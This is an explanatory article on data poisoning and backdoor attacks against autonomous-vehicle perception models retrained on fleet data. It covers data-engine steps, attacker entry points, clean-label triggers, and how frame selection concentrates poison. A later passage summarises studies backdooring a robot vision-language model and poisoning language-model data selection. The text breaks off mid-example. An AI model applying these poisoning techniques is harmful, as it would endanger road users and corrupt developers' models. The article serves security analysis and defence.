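# Data poisoning and injected inputs in the retraining of autonomous-vehicle perception on fleet data

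## How perception models are retrained on fleet data

An automated vehicle finds other road users, lanes, signs and signals with a perception model, a neural network that turns camera, lidar and radar data into a description of the scene. Companies periodically retrain these models on fleet data, meaning the sensor recordings and driving logs that their own or their customers' vehicles gather. Retraining lets a model cope with things it handled badly before. It also creates a risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the next model by changing what the vehicles record or how the recordings are labelled. How much damage this could do depends on details of the retraining process that companies only partly publish.

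### What a perception model does and why it goes out of date

According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, by the robotaxi company Waymo, lidar provides 3D geometry, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Lidar returns a point cloud, the set of 3D points where its laser pulses hit a surface. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a perception component that fuses all three inputs over time. It outputs objects, their meaning (a cyclist, a red light) and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that later parts of the system use to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path.

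Engineers train such a network on recordings paired with labels, usually a bounding box around every object and the name of its class. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output matches the labels, so the network's abilities depend heavily on what its training examples contain. A model that works in one city may do worse in another with different signs, markings and vehicles, and road works can change a street that the training set covered well.

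Vehicles also occasionally encounter unusual road users. In *Technically Speaking* (2021), Motional, a developer of driverless taxis, mentions racing trikes and pedestrians in feather costumes on the Las Vegas Strip. One strange trike might improve the model much more than another thousand ordinary saloon cars, which would barely help. In *AIDE*, Liang, Su and colleagues (2024) say this long tail of rare and unseen objects is why developers must keep collecting and labelling data, which takes considerable human effort.

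### One clip's route through the data engine

Engineers call the repeated cycle of retraining a model on fleet data and releasing it the data engine, or the data flywheel. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Shao et al., 2024) surveyed the systems of leading companies and found that they usually share seven steps: acquisition, storage, selection, labelling, training, simulation or testing, and deployment.

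*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, describes the whole loop in unusual detail. The application was filed in 2019, and the European Patent Office granted it in May 2025. Tesla's working system may differ from the patented design. The table below combines that design with the steps the other companies describe.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what decides |
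|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Live sensor data | A short clip with metadata | Software conditions that engineers send to the vehicle |
| Upload | The clip | A copy on the company's server | The owner's consent, for most customer cars |
| Selection | All uploaded clips | A much smaller set worth labelling | Scoring models and engineers |
| Labelling | Selected clips | Boxes, classes and other labels | A large labelling model, human annotators or both |
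| Review | Labelled clips | Accepted labels, with failures sent back | Human checkers or automatic checks |
| Training | Old and new labelled data | New model weights | Engineers, who choose the data and the weights |
| Testing | The candidate model | A pass or a failure | Test sets, simulation and quality staff |
| Release | The approved model | An over-the-air update | The company's safety process |

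**Recording.** To find clips of a tyre lying in the road, Karpathy's example, engineers collect between a hundred and a thousand pictures of tyres and train a small classifier on them. The classifier reads the values h that an intermediate layer of the vehicle's network has already computed from the camera image, perhaps 1,024 numbers. It calculates a score s = w·h + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b a constant. If s passes a threshold, say 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the car keeps the clip. Since this takes little more computation than one dot product, a car can run dozens of such classifiers at once, and engineers can send out new ones without changing the driving software.

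Further recording conditions narrow the catch. A classifier might collect at most one clip every 30 minutes, or only at dusk, or only after the automated system has disengaged. Recording also works while a human drives. And the server can widen the net: when enough vehicles near one spot report the same kind of object, Karpathy's design lets the server order other cars in the area to send recordings even if their classifiers score low. One object on one slip road can thus yield clips from many cars. (Tesla and others call these conditions "triggers", a word with a different meaning in security research, explained below.)

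Companies also find useful clips by looking for mistakes. In 2021, NVIDIA described how Tesla ran a network in "shadow mode", where it made predictions without controlling the car, and logged its errors. Waymo's Critic model searches the logs of the company's driverless cars for poor driving. Riders and local communities also report problems.

**Upload.** Under Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, a car uploads camera recordings for "fleet learning" only if the owner consents, and the owner can withdraw consent on the touchscreen. According to the *Data Provision Disclosure*, these clips may be several megabytes in size, and cars collect them only in limited scenarios. A collision or an airbag deployment triggers a separate recording. According to the *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, this recording lasts up to 30 seconds, is linked to an account and is used for emergency help and vehicle evaluation.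 That passage does not mention training.

Some of Tesla's data comes from sources other than consenting owners. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) covers marked, company-owned test cars that carry cameras, lidar and radar and record data for training and validation. Robotaxis collect exterior camera data by default from riders in the early-access programme.

Fleet-learning clips are anonymous. In a consent text that Electrek (2018) reprinted, Tesla promised that it had no way to search its system for clips from a specific car. This protects owners, but if it still holds, Tesla could not easily pull every clip from one suspicious vehicle. However, Karpathy's design attaches metadata such as time, location, vehicle type and software version.

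Fleets produce too much data to train on all of it, so developers have to select. Teslarati reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, put the output of Tesla's fleet at the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. According to NVIDIA's 2021 account, the collection built from the fleet's data held roughly a million ten-second clips.

One published method lets the models themselves rank the images. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, built such a system at NVIDIA. They trained several detectors separately and measured how strongly these disagreed. For each position in an image, a detector gives a probability p that an object is centred there, with uncertainty

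H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The score is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. If two detectors both give 0.5, their predictions are uncertain but identical, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but each prediction alone has an uncertainty of 0.47, so the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The image's score is the highest score anywhere in it.

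In the main test, eight detectors scored 2 million night-time images, and the 19,000 highest-ranked went to annotators. Human experts chose another 19,000. Training on the automatically chosen images improved detection of bicycles at night by 5.9%, and training on the experts' choices improved it by 1.4%, measured in mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for object detectors. Part of that gap came from the test images, half of which the system had picked. On the half chosen by the experts, the gains were 3.2% and 2.3%. The method works, but it favours images that confuse the current models, and a scene that somebody has deliberately made strange could confuse them as much as a real but unusual vehicle, such as a racing trike.

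**Labelling.** In automatic labelling, a model produces the training labels. This model is usually larger than the one in the vehicle, and it can also use later frames of a recording, which a moving car cannot wait for. Li and colleagues describe a lidar method that Waymo published in 2021, in which a detector draws boxes around objects in each frame, a tracker links the boxes over time, and a further stage refines every box using all the lidar points recorded from the object. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2025) lists 3D objects, lanes, traffic lights, signs and free space among the outputs of such labelling models.

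In 2021, Motional split labeling between human annotators and a large offline perception system. The annotators labeled scenes in which the vehicle had failed to detect a pedestrian, and the offline system labeled those in which it had detected the pedestrian but predicted the wrong movement. This division makes sense because the recording shows where a detected pedestrian went, whereas a second model may well miss a pedestrian the first one missed.

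**Review.** In the labelling process that Li and colleagues describe, either human experts or an algorithm check the labels against set requirements, and labels that fail go through the process again. In Karpathy's description, either a human or a highly accurate model confirms that the tyre clip shows a tyre. In both processes, a clip could enter the training set without anyone having watched it. Neither the patent nor Waymo's two posts give the share of clips that a person checks.

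The accepted clips join the older data, and some go into a validation set that engineers use to test the new model. An error that runs through a whole batch can therefore end up in both the training and validation data.

phucnsp (2020), in *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production*, a personal blog, describes Tesla's procedure for a new object class, flashing caution lights. Engineers label a first set of images, write a first set of tests and train the network. While tests fail, they ask the fleet for more images like the failures, label those, retrain and add tests. Once the quality team has signed off, the network goes to the car's computer, optionally in shadow mode first. Motional, for its part, required a simulated improvement both on a dedicated set of pedestrian scenes and on its data as a whole.

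**Release.** The vehicles receive the new model as an over-the-air update. Its internal values differ from the old model's, so in Karpathy's design the old recording classifiers expire, and engineers start the next round by training new ones on top of the new model.

### Waymo's outer learning loop

Waymo's posts describe the same cycle, but focus on driving behaviour more than object detection. The company's "outer learning loop" starts when the Critic flags an event in which a driverless car drove poorly. Waymo then generates better behaviours for that event to use as training data. It tests the retrained system in a simulator, and the Critic verifies the fix. Waymo releases the new version onto the road only after confirming, under its safety framework, that there is no unreasonable risk. A separate inner loop trains the system entirely inside the simulator by reinforcement learning, which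 uses rewards and penalties.

The later of the two posts describes how Waymo handles perception data. The company extracts the relevant recordings, categorises them with automatic labelling models, retrains, and validates the result in simulation and then through the safety framework. It uses human judgement for the release decision and the most complex cases. Most of the flagging, labelling and checking is automatic, as expected for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week.

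The models that Waymo trains first are too large to run in a car, so it distils them by training smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large "teacher" models do. The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from a single foundation model. Sharing one base is efficient, but it leaves open whether a fault in that base, such as one caused by poisoned data, would affect both the Driver and the Critic that evaluates it. The car also has a separate validation layer that tests every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, but it is unclear how much this helps when the list of objects is itself wrong.

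### The Mcity Data Engine as an open example

Companies rarely publish how many clips they discard or how they choose between candidate models. In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) released the code for a complete data engine from the University of Michigan and reported figures from one full round. The images came from fisheye cameras above road junctions in Ann Arbor rather than from vehicles, but the steps are the same.

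To improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists, the researchers searched for useful frames with five "open-vocabulary" detectors, models that look for any object a user names in words. Each detector performed poorly alone. One found about a third of the people in a labelled sample, and only some 3% of its detections were right. So the researchers required three of the five to agree on a box. This removed 56.54% of the incoming frames, which showed no pedestrian or cyclist. Keeping only frames with several pedestrians or cyclists raised the share removed to 99.34%.

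From what remained, the team labelled 100 frames by hand. Those frames roughly doubled the number of labelled pedestrians and cyclists, to 2,352. The team then trained a small detector for 1,000 passes over the data, once on the old set and again with the new labels, and saved weights along the way. It still had to decide which weights to deploy:

| Weights chosen for | mAP | Precision | Recall |
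|---|---|---|---|
| Best mAP | +17.45% | +4.17% | −2.45% |
| Best recall | −9.90% | −39.16% | +26.05% |
| Best balance of mAP and F1 | +14.50% | −6.08% | +12.79% |

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, recall is the share of real people that the model detects, and F1 combines the two. The changes are relative to the model without the new labels. All three rows come from the same training run, which left out people in dense crowds. Including them reduced the best gain in mAP to 6.91%. Bogdoll and colleagues recommend the balanced weights because the model with the best recall raises far too many false alarms.

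A hundred frames changed the detector a great deal, but the starting set was tiny. The same frames would count for much less among the hundreds of thousands of images that Haussmann and colleagues used. Even so, only the few frames that survive selection matter in a data engine. People also chose the weights, and that choice moved recall from slightly worse to 26% better without any change in the data.

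### Periodic retraining, online fine-tuning and federated learning

All the retraining described so far happens periodically in a data centre. The vehicle's weights stay fixed between releases, and the company can test each new version before any car drives with it. Engineers can start each round from scratch, as Haussmann and colleagues did, or continue from the previous weights, and this choice affects how long a poisoned clip influences the model.

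Online fine-tuning updates the weights in small steps as new data arrive, on a server or in the vehicle, without a complete training run between updates. This leaves less time for review, and testers have no single finished version to examine. In federated learning, each vehicle computes an update to the model from its own recordings and sends it to a central server, which combines the updates into a new shared model. The recordings never leave the car, so nobody at the company can inspect them.

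Public accounts from Waymo, Tesla and Motional describe central retraining of production perception models, followed by a release. Tesla's patent claims a vehicle that receives an updated network "trained by the remote system". None of the companies' accounts describes a production perception model that changes its own weights on the road or learns from federated updates. Tesla uses "fleet learning" to mean that it learns from clips the fleet sends in, and Motional's "Continuous Learning Framework" retrained its models whenever enough new samples had accumulated, so neither term means that vehicles learn on the road. Whether a vehicle may lawfully learn in service is a question for safety regulation.

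### Poisoning, backdoors and run-time attacks

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants or simply works worse. Randomly shifting bounding boxes, for example, could make a model less accurate. A backdoor, by contrast, is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, is present in the input.

In an invented example, a company has 10,000 training images of road signs, half of them stop signs and half speed-limit signs. An attacker wants the next model to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign has a small yellow square, called the trigger, stuck to it.

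- In a *dirty-label attack* the attacker falsifies labels or bounding boxes. Here, 50 images of stop signs with yellow squares enter the training set under the label "speed limit".
- In a *clean-label attack* every label is correct and only the recorded scene has been altered. The attacker sticks yellow squares on speed-limit signs along roads that the fleet uses, and 50 images of them enter the training set, correctly labelled. Training may nevertheless tie the yellow square to the speed-limit class, so that a square on a stop sign later pushes the output the same way. An annotator would find nothing to correct.

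The poison rate, the share of training samples that the attacker has altered, is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%, in both cases. Suppose the company then tests the new model on 200 stop signs with yellow squares, and the model classifies 170 of them as speed limit signs. The attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model makes the error the attacker wants, is then 85%. The model may be as accurate as before on signs without squares, in which case a test set without yellow squares would not reveal the attack.

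A poison rate depends on the dataset it is measured against. If the 10,000 sign images belong to a dataset of a million, the same attack has a poison rate of 0.005%. Selecting frames also changes the rate. The Mcity filter kept 0.66% of the frames, so an altered frame that passed it would have a share of the kept data about 150 times its share of the raw stream, while one that failed would be discarded.

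A run-time attack, by contrast, uses an input that fools a finished model without influencing its training. The attacker might calculate a pattern that makes an existing model misread a stop sign, then print it and stick it on the sign. The attacker doesn't have to wait for a retraining cycle, but the pattern exploits one model's weaknesses and may stop working after the next update. A backdoor attacker must act before training and wait for the release, but can then trigger the error with a plain yellow square.

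A run-time attack can also poison the training data. Recording conditions are designed to catch events such as a sign that makes the current model fail, so the attack may end up in the data engine. If an annotator labels the clip correctly, the next model will probably be harder to fool in the same way. If a labelling model makes the same mistake as the car, the clip enters the training set as a dirty-label sample, even though nobody intended to poison the data.

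## Where an attacker can enter the pipeline

A clip passes through a camera, the car's computer, a mobile network, the company's servers and often a contractor's office before it reaches the training set, and an attacker can interfere at any of these points. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, but it affects only the clips that cars happen to record there. An attacker who managed to obtain a login to the company's storage could change almost anything.

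Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish three kinds of access. Physical access lets an attacker move objects around the vehicle or interfere with its sensors. Remote access lets an attacker manipulate signals and messages, and privileged access lets an attacker change stored data, software or model weights. The table applies this scheme to the data engine. Its last two columns are inferred from how data engines work, not measured.

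| Entry point | Access needed | What an attacker can change | How far it scales | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | Physical: a public road | Signs, markings and objects, all of which may still get correct labels | One place at a time, though every passing car may record it | Passers-by, the road authority, an annotator who finds the scene odd |
| Sensors | Physical or remote: equipment within range of the car | Lidar points, stripes or glare in images, the recorded position | Cars near the equipment | Checks that compare sensors or successive frames |
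| Vehicle's computer and upload channel | Control of one's own car, or remote access to other people's | Whole clips, with their time and place | One car, or a whole fleet if the cars share a weakness | Server checks on devices and duplicate clips |
| Third-party and public datasets | An account that can contribute, or a breach of the supplier | Images, labels, pre-trained weights | Every developer who uses them | The supplier, or a developer who inspects what arrives |
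| Labelling contractors | An annotator's account or the contractor's systems | Labels and bounding boxes | Every batch the contractor handles | Reviewers, where people do the reviewing |
| Storage and insiders | Privileged | Anything, including the validation data | The whole dataset | Colleagues, and whoever reads the access logs |

### Altered scenes and false sensor signals

An attacker can poison the data without hacking anything, by changing a scene that the fleet's cars film. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a poisoning attacker as someone with access to the training data. When a fleet films public streets, everyone who uses those streets has a little of that access. But the attacker can't control which cars pass, whether they record or whether the clip is selected, and the alteration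 has to stay in place until enough cars have filmed it. The next section covers experiments of this kind with billboards and lidar.

Attacks on sensors aim light or radio signals at the car. Researchers designed most of them as run-time attacks, but a car that is recording at the time also saves the false signal. The car's own sensor produced the recording, so a digital signature would not expose the false signal.

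Gupta and Passerone's survey has several examples. In one experiment, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier identified it as 80 km/h. Another used flickering LEDs. Many cameras expose an image row by row, so a light that flickers too fast for people to see leaves stripes across the sign in the recording. An annotator might see the stripes and blame a faulty camera. Retroreflective patches look harmless by day and shine only when a car's headlights hit them.

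Wang, Wang and Ban's *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* adds false satellite-positioning signals and lidar replay attacks, in which the attacker plays recorded signals back to the sensor. If the false lidar returns form the shape of a car on an empty road, an annotator who also looks at the camera image would see that nothing is there, but a labelling model that uses only lidar would probably draw a box around the points. A model that tracks objects through the whole recording should be harder to fool, because the false car would have to move plausibly from frame to frame.

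Comparing lidar data with camera images offers only limited protection against false points. In the "frustum attack", which Gupta and Passerone also describe, the false points lie along the line of sight to a real object. The camera and lidar then both detect an object in that direction, and only its distance is wrong. The attack's inventors tested it on three lidar-only designs and five models that fuse lidar with cameras.

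A false satellite signal changes the location recorded with the images but not the images themselves. This could trigger recording if the vehicle is set to record at certain locations. It could also match a clip to the wrong part of a map, which matters if the developer checks labels against maps.

### Forged uploads and fake vehicles

An attacker who controls the car's computer can send false data without manipulating what the sensors detect. They can resend an old clip with a new time and place (a replay), edit a clip, or fabricate one. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the attacker controls one end of it.

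Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, showed how an attacker can imitate the navigation app Waze. They set one of their own phones to trust a proxy server they ran, and read the app's messages as they passed through it. Then they wrote a script that sent the same messages without a phone.

Scripting fake vehicles took far less computing power than emulating phones. A laptop could run ten emulated phones, but a server with 2 GB of memory ran 1,000 scripted vehicles using 2% of its processor. The researchers sent these 1,000 vehicles around in a loop at 15 mph on an empty Texas highway at night. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept it on the map until the hour-long test ended.

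On busier roads the fakes have to outvote real drivers. From further tests with two groups of fake cars, one slow and one fast, the researchers inferred that Waze gives extra weight to the larger group:

displayed speed = (majority speed × size of majority + average speed × size of minority) / all cars.

Three fake cars at 10 mph and two real ones at 65 mph have a plain average of 32 mph, but the formula gives (10 × 3 + 32 × 2) / 5 = 18.8 mph, far below the 40 mph at which Waze marked a highway as congested. With two fake cars and three real ones, the formula gives 56 mph, which means no congestion. Forged accidents and road works from Waze also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, but forged congestion did not.

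In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show a false traffic jam by pulling 99 phones through the streets in a cart. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation, and the trick failed whenever the cart stopped.

Both cases show that a service that trusts its devices will accept forged reports, though neither attack poisoned a perception model. A fleet clip is harder to forge than a Waze report because it needs video, and perhaps lidar, that match each other, while a Waze vehicle sends little more than coordinates. But a backdoor attack is easier in one respect. Fake cars on Waze had to outnumber the real ones on the same road, whereas the attacker's clips may well be the only ones that contain the trigger, so no honest clip contradicts them.

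Forged reports might also help an attacker who has altered a real scene. In Karpathy's design for Tesla, when enough vehicles report the same kind of object at one spot, the server orders nearby cars to record. An attacker who could fake those reports would not have to fake any images, because uncompromised cars would film the altered scene. If clips are still as anonymous as Tesla promised its customers in 2018, the company might not notice that several hundred of them came from one car.

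An attacker can also take over real devices instead of inventing fake ones. Kaspersky's *Botnets on wheels* describes dashcam models in which every unit has the same built-in password, which anyone can extract from the manufacturer's app. A few popular models account for most of the market, so one password may open many cameras. Wang and colleagues' defence for Waze has phones confirm over Wi-Fi that they have been near each other. This works against scripted vehicles because they never come near a stranger's phone, but it would do much less against hijacked cameras in real cars.

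### Outside datasets and contractors

Developers also train on data that their own vehicles did not record. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) considers image collections that software assembles from anonymous, unvetted sources, and warns of both a general loss of accuracy and targeted errors on one class. Third-party pre-trained models are another possible entry point. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues count them as part of the supply chain in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 EU report. A backdoor in such a model could carry over into the developer's system even if all of the developer's own clips are clean.

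The closest recent experiment comes from robotics. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) poisoned training data for an open-source model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The attacker reused existing recordings and added a trigger word to the instruction, so the attack needed no robot or filming. At the tested poison rate of 1%, an attacker would need about 230 altered recordings to poison a public collection of about 23,000. It is not known whether the attack still works at that size. The study tried only one trigger word, and even the unpoisoned model did worse when that word appeared.

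One supplier of vehicle footage is the dashcam company Nexar, which sells images and other data from its customers' cameras, according to Malwarebytes' *Nexar dashcam video database hacked* (2025). In 2025 a hacker gained access to terabytes of its recordings, according to 404 Media's *This Company Turns Dashcams into ‘Virtual CCTV Cameras.’ Then Hackers Got In*. The reporter, Joseph Cox, said in the KJZZ interview *A hacker accessed Nexar dash camera videos* (2025) that the hacker claimed to have needed only a couple of hours. These accounts describe the hacker viewing and copying videos. Altering them would also have required write access to the database.

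Labelling contractors can falsify labels directly, and a later section deals with how much harm that does. They are also a way into the rest of the company. IT-Online's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) reports on a security audit in which Kaspersky started from a contractor's wiki and ended up inside a carmaker's vehicles:

1. A previously unknown flaw in the wiki gave the auditors a list of users and scrambled passwords, some of which they managed to guess.
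2. Those logins opened the contractor's issue tracker, which contained a file of scrambled passwords for one of the carmaker's telematics servers, the machines that exchange data with the cars.
3. A badly configured firewall had left internal servers exposed. On one of them the auditors found a second contractor's credentials, and these gave them full control of the telematics system.
4. From there they could install modified firmware on a car's communication unit and reach the engine and transmission.

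The audit examined control of the vehicle, and the contractor was not involved in labelling. But if camera recordings pass through the communication unit, modified firmware might be able to replace them before upload. This is the closest documented case to forging uploads from an entire fleet.

### Storage, insiders and vehicle back ends

Once clips are in storage, an attacker with the right permissions can add, alter or delete them. Deletion could be the hardest to spot because it leaves no strange image to find. For example, removing most of the clips of wheelchair users would make the next model worse at detecting them, and the missing clips might look like an ordinary gap in the data. Gupta and Passerone list phishing, malware, compromised storage and dishonest employees or contractors as routes for stealing data. An attacker could also use any of these routes to poison the data if it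 gave them write access.

The breaches on record mostly gave access to the systems that connect cars to their makers:

- **Volkswagen, 2024.** A software subsidiary left movement data from about 800,000 electric cars within easy reach in Amazon's cloud, as heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reported. CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024) adds that the data was online for months and gave precise locations for 460,000 of the cars.
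- **Subaru, 2024.** Curry, in *Hacking Subaru*, describes a flaw that he and Shubham Shah found in the company's connected-car service. It gave access to every customer account in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could start, stop and unlock any car and see where it had been over the past year, to within five metres.
- **Two unnamed carmakers, 2026.** The same two researchers got into both companies' login servers with the username and password "admin", according to Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password*. They ran their own code there and changed a test customer's email address and password. The owner's app stayed logged in throughout, so a real customer would have noticed nothing. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that they also found administrator passwords written into the code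 of a web page.

The 2026 case matters most here because the researchers changed customer records as well as reading them. None of the three accounts describes anyone reaching a training set, so the breaches are evidence of access but not of a poisoned perception model. A company may also keep its training data on separate, better-protected systems.

A Swedish study of 413 flaws in automotive software from 2022 to 2024 found that the share in mobile apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in a decade, according to CHIP's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026). TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* reports that the security company Upstream counted 494 public incidents in the industry in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. Attackers carried out about 92% of the 2025 incidents remotely, and back-end servers and their interfaces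 were the main point of exposure.

### How selection can concentrate poison

A few altered clips among millions may seem harmless, but selection as strict as Mcity's could multiply their share.

Let p be the poisoned share of all clips, s1 the probability that a poisoned clip survives selection and s0 the probability that an ordinary one does. Out of N clips, N·p·s1 poisoned and N·(1 − p)·s0 ordinary clips remain, so the poison rate after selection is

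p·s1 / (p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0).

If a fleet uploads 10 million clips and 100 are poisoned, the poison rate p is 0.001%. If selection then keeps 50% of the poisoned clips and 0.1% of the others, 50 poisoned clips remain among roughly 10,000 ordinary ones. This raises the poison rate to about 0.5%, almost 500 times as high. These values are illustrative because no company has published its own.

The denominator in the formula, b, is the fraction of all clips that the company keeps. Selection multiplies the poison rate by s1/b, which cannot exceed 1/b. An attacker whose clips get through can therefore gain more from a more selective data engine. Selection can concentrate poison at most tenfold if the company keeps one clip in ten, and at most a thousandfold if it keeps one in a thousand.

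A clip usually has to pass several stages of selection. A stage that accepts poisoned and ordinary clips at the same rate, as the owner's consent to uploading probably does, cancels out of the formula. A stage that rejects every altered clip reduces s1 to zero. A near-duplicate filter could lower s1 by discarding most of the clips that a hundred cars took of the same altered sign.

Whether an attacker can reach a high s1 depends on how the company selects data. If the recording condition is a tyre on the road, the attacker may only need to put one there with the trigger next to it. This requires guessing what the engineers are looking for, but no knowledge of the model. Selection by uncertainty, such as NVIDIA's method of picking images on which its detectors disagree, is harder to target. Most research on attacking selection concerns this second kind, known as active learning, in which a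 model chooses the examples for people to label.

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) considers an attacker who knows which examples a learner will ask about and can corrupt a fixed share of the data. In theory, this attacker can corrupt every example the learner asks about first, until that share is used up.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) tests an attack on the step that selects images for labelling. The classifier used a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and learned only how to map features to classes. The attackers added faint noise to 500 images of different classes so that all of them produced nearly the same features. This made the classifier very uncertain about these images, so they were selected for labelling. Clean images outnumbered the poisoned ones eight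 to one, yet all 500 images selected were poisoned. The classifier's accuracy was 34%, compared with 86% without the attack, even though the labels were correct. The attackers had to know the pretrained network, but not the classifier or the selection method. Retraining that network along with the rest of the model removed the effect completely, so fleet developers who already retrain their whole model would have this protection.

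Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, planted a backdoor by exploiting how a model selects images for labelling. They altered 0.5% of the unlabelled images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each altered image carried a faint wave pattern as its trigger and kept its correct label. They also tried many small variations of every image, such as blur or changed brightness, and kept the one that made the model most uncertain. The model then picked images for labelling in ten rounds of 1% each.

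The selection method chose 89.4% of the altered images, nearly all in the first round. In a pool of 10,000 images, that means about 45 of the first 100 labelled were poisoned, whereas random selection would have picked fewer than one. Over all ten rounds, about 4.5% of the selected images were poisoned, nine times the share in the original pool. The attack success rate reached 44%, compared with 16% under random selection and 46% when the researchers forced every altered image into the first round.

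However, the attackers had the model's exact weights. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images on a different model, the advantage over random selection disappeared, because images that confuse one network don't reliably confuse another. A determined attacker might extract the weights from a car they own, but those weights may not help much if the company selects images with larger models on its servers, or with eight separately trained detectors as NVIDIA did. The attackers also edited pixels directly, whereas an attacker on the street would need a pattern that still works at a distance, in rain and in changing light.

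Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, derived and tested the same formula, divided by p, for software that scores training texts for language models and keeps the best. Their attacker wrote many versions of each harmful text, scored them with a copy of the selector and submitted the highest-scoring one that was still harmful. When 1% of the submitted texts were poisoned, selection raised their share 10.78-fold. With one selector, the share of texts that teach a model to refuse harmless requests rose 1.21-fold without this preparation and 6.07-fold with it.

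The results varied greatly with the pairing of selector and attack. That same selector kept none of the texts containing insecure code, while another selector concentrated them 6.67-fold and slightly diluted the refusal texts. There is therefore no general value of s1, and a developer would have to measure it for each selection method and each kind of poison. The calculation gives a plausible worst case for vehicles, but nobody in these studies tested it on a fleet.

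Mixing several selection methods makes an attack harder. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) found that a mixed strategy defeated an earlier attack on active learning with little loss of accuracy. It would help less in the fleet example above, where choosing half of the clips at random would only halve the poison rate, to about 0.25%.

### Whether anyone has done it

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, knew of no real poisoning incident from the media or earlier research. They also graded published attacks on vehicle AI on four levels, by how close they come to real traffic. A second-level attack works on a relevant task such as reading traffic signs, a third-level attack works on a test vehicle, and a fourth-level attack works on a car in ordinary traffic. All but one of the poisoning attacks they listed were at the second level. The exception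 disturbed lane detection on a small test vehicle.

Later evidence is thin and doesn't change this. Upstream's report on 2025 includes training-data poisoning among the new risks to the industry, but TechTime's article on the report cites no cases. The real-world demonstrations that Gupta and Passerone mention in 2026, such as altered signs, false lidar obstacles and patterned clothing, are run-time attacks. The transport survey by Wang and colleagues uses "poisoning" for any manipulated input, including false satellite signals, so its statement that researchers have already carried out poisoning attacks in practice may not refer to training data.

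The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Fernández Llorca and colleagues think that a model whose accuracy had merely been lowered by poisoning would probably fail a company's tests, but that a backdoor is easy to overlook. Even when the trigger appears, there might be no crash to investigate, because fooling the model does not always make the vehicle fail, as Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out.

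## Altered scenes with correct labels

An attacker who can only change what the cars film cannot control the labels. Annotators will still label a red light red and a car a car. The attack therefore works only if the network learns a false cue from correctly labeled examples. Researchers have shown this clearly in a driving simulator and less clearly with lidar recordings. On real vehicles, they have shown only the last step, in which they present the trigger to a model that they poisoned by editing image files.

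### How a network learns a false cue from true labels

Training changes a network's weights in whatever way reduces its errors on the training examples, whether the image features it relies on are the reason for the label or merely tend to appear with it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a shortcut if it works on data that resemble the training data but fails elsewhere.

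Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because position and shape would have predicted the label equally well in every added image. They make the same point about very large datasets, which still contain many such coincidences.

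Driving data contain coincidental correlations even without an attacker. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes a driving model that uses a nearby stroller as evidence that an object is a pedestrian. If cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, a model may learn to slow down at any intersection. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes a related failure in segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. When a correlation from the training data no longer holds, a model may still outline an object correctly but give it the wrong class.

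An attacker can create a coincidence on purpose. Take a simplified traffic-light classifier, with y = +1 for green and y = −1 for red. The lamp gives the classifier a signal x₁ = y. Next to the light is a large picture that the attacker changes whenever the light changes, and this gives a stronger signal, x₂ = 2y. The classifier computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "green" if s is positive. Both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its signal, so w₂ is always twice w₁. The results are as follows:

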